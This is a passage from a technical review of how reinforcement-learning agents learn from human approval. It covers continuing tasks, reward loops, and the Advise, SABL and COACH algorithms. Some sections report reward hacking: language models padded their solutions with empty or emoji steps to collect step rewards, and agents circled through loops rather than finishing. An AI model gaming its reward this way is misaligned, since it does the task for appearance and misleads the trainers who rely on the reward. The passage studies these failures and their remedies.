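Knox and Stone solved this by making the task continuing. The agent treats reaching the goal as a move back to the starting cell, and it counts reward from the next trip as a consequence of finishing this one. Trainers see the same maze, but reaching the goal no longer cuts the agent off from future reward.

In the earlier example, the path to the goal takes six steps and earns 15, an average of 2.5 per step. If the agent can start again each time it reaches the goal, repeating this path is worth about 246 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the loop is still worth 50. Restarting would also help the robot in the first section that paced back and forth because its trainer rewarded only forward steps. Pacing earns 0.5 per step, while walking to the trainer and starting again earns 1 per step.

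It also no longer matters how generous the trainer is overall. If every step earns an extra point, every policy gains the same amount, because no policy ends the task. The agent can still get stuck if the trainer rewards a detour more per step than the route to the goal. But the trainer now has to make the right behaviour earn more than the wrong behaviour, which is much closer to what people already try to do.

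Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment with this version of the task and kept 107 trainers for the analysis. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well. Those with 0.99 were the most likely to reach the goal five times, but the difference from the other three groups was not significant. The agents with $\gamma = 1$ did worse, as Knox and Stone expected. Without discounting, the total reward in a task that never ends can be infinite for both good and bad policies, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

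According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time people had consistently succeeded in training a non-myopic agent with live reward. For discount factors up to 0.9, trainers who gave a higher proportion of reward tended to have more successful agents, whereas a high proportion had previously been a sign of problems.

### Did the far-sighted agents learn the goal?

Myopic agents learned the route about as well as agents that looked ahead, so looking ahead is useful only if agents learn something more from it. Knox and Stone tested whether they do, using agents that had already reached the goal five times within 300 steps.

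First, they started each agent from each of ten cells off the best route. The agent might never have visited these cells during training, so its trainer might never have shown it what to do there. Of the 19 successful agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some agents may have explored these cells more than others during training.

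For the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route two cells before the goal. They set the predicted reward for moving into the blocked cell to 0, so that the agent wouldn't keep trying to collect praise it had earned there before. The agent then had to find another way to the goal within 100 steps:

| Discount factor | Agents that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
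| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The nine agents that found another way had learned that the goal was worth reaching, separately from the route their trainers had taught them. The other ten knew the route but couldn't find another. A likely reason for the difference is that trainers vary in how much they reward reaching the goal compared with the steps leading to it, but Knox and Stone did not test this.

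Success in this test also depended on VI-TAMER already knowing where every move in the maze led. An agent without this knowledge would have had to explore to find a detour, even if it knew where the goal was.

### When the agent can't consider every state

VI-TAMER can sweep through 30 cells 40 times between steps, but no computer could do this for Tetris, which has more than $2^{200}$ states. Algorithms for large tasks mostly update states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone call this a *local bias*, and they built a second planner, aVI-TAMER, to test its effect. This planner repeatedly simulates up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell and updates only the states it passes through.

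Knox and Stone compared the two planners in the continuing version of the maze, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The typical VI-TAMER agent first reached the goal after 70 steps, while the typical aVI-TAMER agent took 250. The aVI-TAMER agents, whose updates are locally biased, were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times in a session. They made far fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference, because even four times as many updates would have extended the thorough part of the search by less than one step.

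They blame the combination of local bias and praise. Every state starts with a value of 0. When the trainer gives mostly positive reward, the values of nearby cells rise, while distant cells stay at 0. The agent therefore prefers to stay where it has already been, so those cells are updated even more. Because the agent never gets near the goal, the trainer cannot reward the steps that would make the goal attractive.

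In this setting, the continuing version had no clear advantage over the episodic one. It may have helped agents keep what they had learned. Of the agents that completed the shortest route early on, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. With so few agents, this difference could be due to chance.

The stored Mountain Car feedback gave a somewhat better result. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing, agents with discount factors of 0.3 or more reached the goal sooner than in the episodic version. At 0.99, they took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode. Even so, agents with discount factors above 0.9 performed much worse than those with lower values, and the best value, 0.7, was not significantly better than 0. These agents also updated only the states they visited, but unlike a new agent in the maze, they had reward models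 that already included feedback from complete trips to the goal.

In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tried to overcome local bias by giving the agent a single demonstration. They inferred a reward function that would explain the demonstrated route, used it as the initial reward model, and then let the trainer correct it with ordinary feedback. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, agents in the same 30-cell maze learned the best route within three or four episodes, compared with five to eight without the demonstration.

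But one of the researchers trained all the agents. Without the demonstration, between 75% and 82% of this trainer's feedback was negative, so the experiment doesn't show whether a demonstration would help an agent whose trainer mostly praises it. The method also requires a trainer who can do the task, which isn't necessary when training with approval alone.

### Adding a way to fail

Until then, the task could end only in success, so Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. Falling in ended the episode in the episodic version and sent the agent back to the start in the continuing version. Workers trained agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ in four groups, one for each combination of planner and task version, with 14 to 16 workers per group.

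VI-TAMER with the continuing task did best and was far more likely to reach the goal ten times than VI-TAMER with the episodic task. This result is stronger evidence for the continuing version than the earlier experiments are, because Knox and Stone randomly assigned workers to the two versions within the same study.

In the episodic task, agents with aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, were significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than those with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find positive circuits. If the agent's objective conflicts with what the trainer wants, maximising that objective more effectively can make the result worse.

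For the locally biased planner, the pit did not increase the advantage of the continuing version, although Knox and Stone had expected it to. The pit may even have helped these agents by giving them an intermediate destination, where they received feedback on cells they would otherwise not have visited.

### Other ways to break the loop

A simpler solution would be to make all reward negative. No loop could then have a positive total, and the agent would get the highest total by finishing as soon as possible. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to finish. But suppose the pit is 3 steps away, the water is 19 steps away and every step gives a reward of $-1$. At $\gamma = 1$, the total is $-3$ for falling into the pit and $-19$ for reaching the water, so the agent heads for the pit. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because it assumes that every ending is a success, which should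 be for the trainer to decide.

Another option is to give the agent a constant positive reward after it finishes. Knox and Stone think this makes biological sense, since an animal that completes one activity is free to seek reward elsewhere. They did not test it directly, but the continuing task is a version of the same idea, because it sets the value of finishing equal to what the agent can expect to earn from a new start. A constant reward would have to be the right size, and the agent would also get it for falling into the pit.

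Designers of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents often encourage exploration by giving unvisited states high initial values. This could counteract local bias, because distant cells would look better than familiar ones. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give two reasons it would work badly with human trainers. The agent would spend a long time trying things that the trainer had discouraged, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes with every piece of feedback. If the agent resets its values each time, it loses what it has learned, but if it sets them only once, it won't explore again when the rewards change. In the later article, they suggest starting the values at a realistic estimate of average reward instead, but leave this for future work.

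Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, proposed randomly turning some praise into punishment when a trainer is too generous. Their program compares the trainer's feedback with a coded reward to decide whether the praise is deserved. In small tests, this helped when half or two-thirds of the feedback was positive, and made no difference when the feedback was ideal. But someone must define good behaviour in advance, so the trainer no longer has full control over the task. They also present positive circuits as a problem for TAMER itself. A TAMER agent doesn't add up future reward, however, so it goes in circles only if the trainer has made a wrong move look better than the right one in some state.

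A more general solution is to reward progress. Software can assign each state a number for how much of the task is complete, and make the agent's reward the change in that number. The rewards around any loop then add up to 0, because the agent ends where it began. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train AI models on long tasks involving images. Its program rewarded each subgoal once, and took the reward back if the agent lost the evidence it needed. Agents trained this way completed 3.2 percentage points more tasks than agents rewarded again at every step for subgoals they had already achieved.

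A human trainer could do something similar by regularly rating how close the agent is to finishing, and software could calculate the change between ratings. But people who press keys for good and bad moves are judging actions, and their feedback doesn't contain such ratings.

### Beyond the 30-cell maze

These experiments covered a narrow range of tasks. In the maze, each move always had the same result, the agent knew all the results in advance, and training lasted a few minutes. Knox and Stone warned that a different interface, set of instructions or task might change the outcome. They recommended myopic learning for practical applications, since agents in complex tasks would probably have a local bias. For research, they recommended non-myopic learning in continuing tasks because of what such agents might eventually learn about a trainer's goals.

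Positive circuits also occur outside mazes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems, using a second model to reward each step of the solution. The language models learned to add correct but unnecessary steps, and later to add steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. Even a meaningless step could earn a reward of 0.1 or 0.2, so a model could increase its total reward by writing more steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a model kept producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

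Gao and colleagues tested two remedies that resemble those for human reward, and both made training more stable. One lowered all the step rewards so that none was above 0, and the other used the difference between the rewards for neighbouring steps. Removing positive rewards is safer for these models than in the maze with the pit, because the models received a separate reward for a correct final answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, which subtracts 0.3 points when a model repeats itself without reaching the right answer.

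Loops can also appear when an agent learns from comparisons. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. If the clips are equally long, adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total. The program therefore can't infer that number from the choices, even though the number can determine whether an agent finishes an episodic task or goes in circles.

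*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studied this in 90 small grid worlds, with choices generated by a program. It compared agents that added up the learned reward over time with agents that always took the action with the highest immediate value. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the task was supposed to end. Including clips that continued after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

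Knox and colleagues also point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT used a discount factor of 0 when training them on human preferences. A conversation can have many turns, but the developers treated each reply as a separate decision and ignored its effect on later replies.

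## Is approval a reward, a label or a comparison?

When a trainer presses the positive key as an agent turns left, the software records +1. That number can mean at least three things. It may be an amount of reward, which the agent should predict or collect. It may be a label, meaning that turning left was the right action here. Or it may be a comparison, meaning that turning left was better than what the agent usually does. An agent designed around the wrong interpretation can learn the wrong behavior even when the trainer's feedback is sensible.

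### Approval as a quantity

Cobot, TAMER and VI-TAMER all treat approval as a quantity, which keeps more of the trainer's information than treating it as a label or a comparison. If one action earns three presses of praise and another earns one, the agent can learn which the trainer likes better. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, prefer to treat approval as a label, but they concede that their model can't express this difference because it estimates only how likely each action is to be the correct one. A quantity can also convey a goal, as it did for the VI-TAMER agents that found a detour when their usual route was blocked. With a quantity, the agent's designer also doesn't have to guess how often trainers make mistakes or how many actions in a state are right.

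These advantages depend on the size of the number being meaningful. Loftin and colleagues doubt that it always is, since a trainer may press a key several times out of frustration or because of how the agent is doing overall. Their experiments allowed one level of reward and one of punishment. The software counted only the last signal after each action, so a trainer who hit the wrong key could correct the mistake by pressing the other one.

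Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), raise a problem for agents that, unlike TAMER, add up future reward. If an agent makes a mess and is then praised for each step of cleaning it up, the punishment for the mess has to outweigh all that praise. Otherwise the agent earns net reward by repeating the cycle, which is another positive circuit. To punish the mess enough, the trainer would have to estimate all the future rewards before judging the first action, which few people are likely to do.

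### Approval as evidence about the right action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the agent has just taken. The feedback shapes the policy directly instead of being converted into a reward. The paper's algorithm, Advise, describes the trainer by a single number, the *consistency* $C$, the probability that a label is correct.

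Suppose an action in some state has received $r$ "right" labels and $w$ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of getting these labels is $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it isn't, the probability is $(1-C)^r C^w$. Assume that both possibilities were equally likely before any feedback, and that the trainer's mistakes are independent of each other. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is optimal:

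$$P = \frac{C^r(1-C)^w}{C^r(1-C)^w + (1-C)^r C^w}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $C^w(1-C)^w$ leaves only the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones, $\Delta = r - w$:

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and a surplus of three "right" labels, the probability that the action is right is $0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008)$, or about 0.985. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 here, so three of them make the odds 64 to 1. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones give the same probability as three "right" labels alone. At $C = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 a "right" label counts as evidence against the action.

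Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one optimal action in mind for each state, so labels for the other actions matter too. The probability of choosing action $a$ is then proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

If a state has four actions, and one has a surplus of 3 while the others have no labels, the four values are in the ratio 64:1:1:1. The favoured action gets a probability of 64/67, or about 0.955. This is lower than the 0.985 for two actions because each action starts with one chance in four instead of one in two.

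Advise runs alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which estimates from experience how likely each action is to be best. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it gets from the trainer's labels, so nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. If experience gives left 30% and right 70%, and the labels give left 90% and right 10%, the products are 0.27 and 0.07, so the agent goes left 79% of the time.

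Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer, which labelled actions in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often the trainer gave a label and how often the label was correct. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn labels into numerical rewards. On a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when it received a correct label after every action. The best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16.

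The results were closer when the simulated trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time. Advise still led in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09, but another method beat it in Pac-Man, with 0.25 against 0.13. Advise had a more consistent advantage in avoiding harm. Its lowest score in any condition was −0.01, while each of the other methods clearly worsened learning in at least one condition. Advise also helped in a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, where the others made almost no difference without retuning.

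These tests favoured Advise, because the simulated trainer made mistakes in exactly the way the algorithm assumes and the algorithm was given the true value of $C$. When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate to 0.55 instead of the true 0.8, most of the benefit disappeared. Setting it to 1 makes the algorithm treat a single label as certain, even a mistaken one. This sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

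Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 human trainers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man. The character paused after each move to give them time to press a key for "correct" or "bad". Each person's labels went to agents that also learned from the game's score, with $C$ set to 0.7. The formula was the one for a single action, so several actions in a state could be right. The researchers measured the average score over 1,000 games on two boards:

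| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| Human trainers | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the program. They found that the program sometimes labelled a good move "bad" because the move belonged to a different way of winning, and they suggest that people did better by accepting several strategies. The result therefore reflects the program's weakness as much as the trainers' skill. It still shows that human labels can help an agent when it is clear which move each label refers to.

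### What silence means

The human trainers gave no label for 30% of the moves, and Advise learns nothing from unlabeled moves. Cederborg and colleagues found that their agents learned better if the software counted silence as approval, even when trainers had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better.

This doesn't show that the trainers meant silence as approval. The researchers had recorded themselves playing the game, so the moves were better than random, and labelling them all "good" worked better than labelling them all "bad", whatever the trainers thought. The instructions also affected the labels. When trainers heard that silence would count as approval, their agents' scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as with the program's labels.

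*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to interpret a trainer's silence based on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for success and rarely punish, so the dog can infer from a missing treat that it did something wrong. If a trainer mostly punishes, silence suggests that the action was right.

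Their method, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), uses three numbers to describe a trainer. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action they judge right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one they judge wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

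$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

For example, suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and that an agent tries one of four actions when each is equally likely to be right. The trainer does nothing:

| Trainer's habit | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Chance the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 7% |
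| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 60% |
| Does both equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |

In practice the agent doesn't know the trainer's habits at the start. An extended version, I-SABL, infers them during training. If explicit feedback has already shown which actions are right in some states, the agent can see how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and apply the pattern elsewhere. In each state, I-SABL chooses the action with the highest value of

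$$k\,(n^+ - n^-) + b\,n^0$$

where $n^+$, $n^-$ and $n^0$ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. The first part is the surplus from Advise, multiplied by a positive weight. The weight $b$ is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. The agent starts with a guess at the policy, finds which habits would best explain the feedback under that policy, and uses them to recalculate the weights and the policy. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

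Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field while rats arrived from 12 points around the edge, and people taught the dog to run towards each rat. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one agent. With SABL, the dog learned the right direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward.

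The difference can't have come from interpreting silence, because this version of SABL assumed that trainers were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions. It may have come from how SABL handles mistakes. SABL used only the last signal after each action, while the numerical methods added up all of them.

The second study is a better test of whether silence is informative, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Among the 26 people who finished training at least one agent, I-SABL learned the complete policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Many of these participants had trained dogs, and such people tended to reward far more often than they punished, so SABL had to ignore much of what they communicated.

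The benefit will be smaller with other trainers. Loftin and colleagues classified 227 sessions from the two studies. In 125, trainers usually rewarded right actions but stayed silent after wrong ones, and in 93 they usually responded to both. Trainers relied mainly on punishment in 6 sessions and rarely responded at all in 3. But when paid online workers trained the same dog, they gave both reward and punishment frequently in 85% of sessions. Changing the dog to a robot made no significant difference.

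The estimated error rate was 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid workers. These rates imply a consistency of more than 0.9, well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, though the behaviour was easy to judge because trainers could see whether the dog had run towards the rat.

I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer study, this was roughly true in 85% of sessions. The most common change was from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was usually right, trainers began to single out its mistakes. If so, their feedback depended partly on how well the dog was doing.

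### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this dependence directly by asking online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a forbidden area. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. The workers then watched three walks and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50.

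The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On the third walk, every dog took a detour that was safe but longer than necessary. Only the first two walks differed between groups:

| Group | First two walks | Third walk | Mean rating of the third walk's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Through the forbidden area | Detour | 9.8 |
| Steady | Detour | Detour | −18.3 |
| Degrading | Shortest safe route | Detour | −10.8 |

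On average, people who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished. This group, whose dog had improved, differed significantly from each of the other two. A fixed reward or a fixed label can't explain the difference. Fatigue among trainers might explain earlier evidence, such as the fading feedback given to Cobot, but it wouldn't turn praise into punishment after two short walks.

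MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose that, from the dog's starting point, crossing the forbidden area is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 10. While the dog always crosses the forbidden area, $V$ is 0 and the detour's advantage is 5. Once the dog always takes the detour, $V$ is 5 and the detour's advantage is 0. Once the dog always takes the shortest safe route, $V$ is 10 and the detour's advantage is −5. A trainer who followed the advantage would first praise the detour, then ignore it, then punish it, even though their opinion of what each route is worth hadn't changed.

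MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this matches how behaviour analysts are trained. The analysts reduce praise as a good action becomes routine, give more praise for larger improvements, and reward an imperfect action only until the learner can do better. Their practice is close to Skinner's original idea of shaping through successive approximations.

The study supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that always takes the detour gets an advantage of 0 for it, but workers in the steady group punished it. Their average rating was lower than the degrading group's, but not significantly. Workers seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the shortest route they had been asked to teach, as well as with its past behaviour.

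### How COACH learns from comparisons

MacGlashan and colleagues built the Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) algorithm for such feedback. In a standard actor-critic algorithm, the *actor* is a policy with adjustable parameters, $\theta$, and the *critic* is a learned estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH keeps the actor but replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback.

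Its learning rule starts from a known result about how changing $\theta$ affects performance, $\rho$, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the change in $\theta$ that most quickly makes action $a$ more likely. To improve, the agent should shift probability towards actions with higher values.

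Three steps turn this into a rule for a single piece of feedback:

1. Replace $Q^\pi$ with the advantage. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for every action, therefore leaves the sum unchanged.
2. Use only the action the agent took. Common actions come up more often, so divide the update by $\pi(s,a)$ to avoid giving them extra weight.
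3. Use the trainer's feedback, $f$, as the advantage.

The result, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Suppose the agent has two equally likely actions, each with an adjustable preference that an exponential formula (softmax) turns into a probability. With a step size of 0.5, one reward of 1 raises an action's probability from 50% to 62%. Each further reward raises it by less, and after ten rewards it is 91%. When the trainer is silent, $f = 0$ and the policy doesn't change. This is right for an action that the agent already takes every time, because its advantage is 0.

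COACH's convergence result assumes that, on average, feedback equals the advantage or differs from it by an amount that is the same for all actions in a state. A trainer can therefore be equally generous to every action without changing the average direction of learning. Under this assumption, COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

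A trainer can't meet this condition exactly. They would have to know the long-term value of each action and, as MacGlashan and colleagues admit, "peer inside" the agent to see how likely it was to choose each one. In practice, people estimate the agent's policy from what they see. Their punishment of steady dogs also suggests that their feedback departs systematically from the advantage. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies only to an ideal trainer.

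### What happens when the reading is wrong

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with a simplified TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises future reward. The agents had to cross a grid of 40 cells while avoiding a forbidden strip. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
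|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, punishment in the forbidden strip | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly until feedback also reached earlier actions |
| The same, plus a reward for each correct action | Avoided the goal to keep collecting reward | Did best | Did almost as well |
| The advantage of each action | Learned slowly, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

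Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The experiment therefore shows how much misinterpreting feedback can impair learning, but not which interpretation fits people. COACH handled a change of feedback best, which is useful when a trainer's behavior is hard to predict. However, the comparison puts TAMER at a disadvantage because it used a simplified version that added each piece of feedback to a running total. The real algorithm compares each piece with a prediction and corrects the error.

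### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, taught the robot behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, using a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4.

At this speed, feedback has to apply to many past actions. COACH first skips the latest six steps, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It then uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades at every step. For the +1 and −1 buttons, an action's record fades to about 21% of its strength after another second. For the +4 button, about 83% remains after a minute, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

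| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Turn away from the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
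| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the trainer's checks. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, did the same with the cylinder, and then put both objects in view. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave it a +4 for the whole trip. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

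TAMER couldn't learn from the lure because it has no way to reward such a long sequence. It failed at "alternate" because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced this forgetting to how TAMER treats the size of a reward. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward. The earlier rapid presses had led TAMER to predict a large reward for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

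The example shows a real flaw in predicting quantities, since people do give less praise for familiar successes. The overall comparison is less conclusive because the only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. That suits COACH but misleads TAMER. As with Nexi, the study doesn't show how well an outsider would train the robot.

### How researchers now classify these methods

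In his 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma classes TAMER as reward replacement and policy shaping and COACH as "reward-adjacent adaptive guidance", because these two leave any coded reward unchanged and act on the choice of actions or on the policy update. Of the three, he credits only COACH with a formal guarantee, and lists the evidence for TAMER and policy shaping as empirical.

He also applies the idea of comparison to signals that don't come from people. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, for example, shrinks as the agent gets to know them. He argues that such signals are closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, but says it is an open question whether treating them as rewards makes learning unstable.

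### A trainer who grows stricter

The dog from the user study can show how the three readings differ when standards rise. Suppose it has stopped crossing the forbidden area and now takes the detour. The trainer praises the detour ten times, then decides that the dog should do better and punishes the next five detours. The dog hasn't yet tried the shortest safe route:

| Reading | After ten rewards | After five punishments | What the dog does next |
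|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity (TAMER, step size 0.1) | Predicted reward for the detour is 0.65 | Prediction is −0.02 | Tries the shortest route, whose prediction is still 0 |
| Label (Advise, $C = 0.8$) | Odds favour the detour by about a million to one | Odds are about a thousand to one | Keeps taking the detour |
| Comparison (COACH, step size 0.5) | Takes the detour 91% of the time | Takes it 84% of the time | Tries the shortest route about once in six walks |

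TAMER switches routes first because new feedback gradually replaces old feedback, which is also why the TurtleBot forgot. How quickly it switches depends on the step size, and at 0.01 it would need ten punishments. Advise assumes that the right action never changes, so it treats the punishments as probable mistakes. Ten punishments would just make the two routes equally likely.

COACH doesn't have to treat either the early praise or the later punishment as a mistake. It reacts weakly to punishment of an established habit, but strongly to praise for a rare action. After the five punishments, three rewards for the shortest route would make that route the more likely choice.

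A trainer who judges by improvement would probably stop praising the detour well before the tenth time. TAMER and Advise would ignore the silence, and COACH would leave the policy unchanged. I-SABL might treat the silence as evidence that the detour was correct, if it had learned that this trainer often says nothing after a correct action.

Fading praise causes a different problem for an agent that adds up future reward, because the agent receives less reward as its behavior improves. If the trainer praises each return to the detour more than they punish each lapse, the dog can get more reward by crossing the forbidden area now and then.

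## How can human reward be combined with a coded reward?

A coded reward function does not change with the agent's performance, and the agent still receives reward from it after the trainer leaves. But this reward often carries little information. In checkers, for example, it is typically 0 until the game ends. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call this signal "poor yet flawless". It is flawless only because it defines good play. Human reward carries information about individual moves, but trainers make mistakes, accept low standards and get bored.

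This fits the Tetris results, in which TAMER agents learned quickly and then levelled off far below the best algorithms. An agent that uses both human and coded reward might learn quickly and keep improving. *CueLearner* (2025) points out that access to a coded reward reduces the amount of human data required, so the agent might also need less feedback from the trainer.

In Knox and Stone's combined method, TAMER+RL, the trainer no longer defines good behaviour. Only the coded reward does, and human reward serves as guidance. A combination therefore succeeds if the agent learns faster and the best policy stays the same.

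### Adding the two rewards

The obvious method is to add the predicted human reward, $\hat{H}$, to the coded reward, with a weight $\beta$:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

The kitchen robot Sophie learned from a similar sum, but with the trainer's actual reward instead of a predicted one. GUIDE also adds human feedback to a sparse coded reward, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the weighted form above.

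Adding rewards together can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the last step into the goal, with no discounting. Walking straight to the goal earns 97. Suppose a designer tries to help by adding 3 points for each of the three steps towards the last position. The straight walk now earns 106, but a step forward and a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat that pair of steps as often as it likes before finishing, so it can always earn more by delaying the goal.

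This is another positive circuit. It would not appear with a bonus of less than 2 points, because going back and forth would still lose points. But a designer who adds human reward rarely knows the safe weight in advance, because that weight depends on every loop the agent might discover.

### A bonus that cancels around every loop

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids the problem at any size. It is a general version of rewarding progress. Each state has a *potential*, $\Phi(s)$, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

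$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus. The straight walk earns 106, the original 97 plus 9, and every other route from the same start to the goal also gains 9.

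The general proof adds up the bonuses along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

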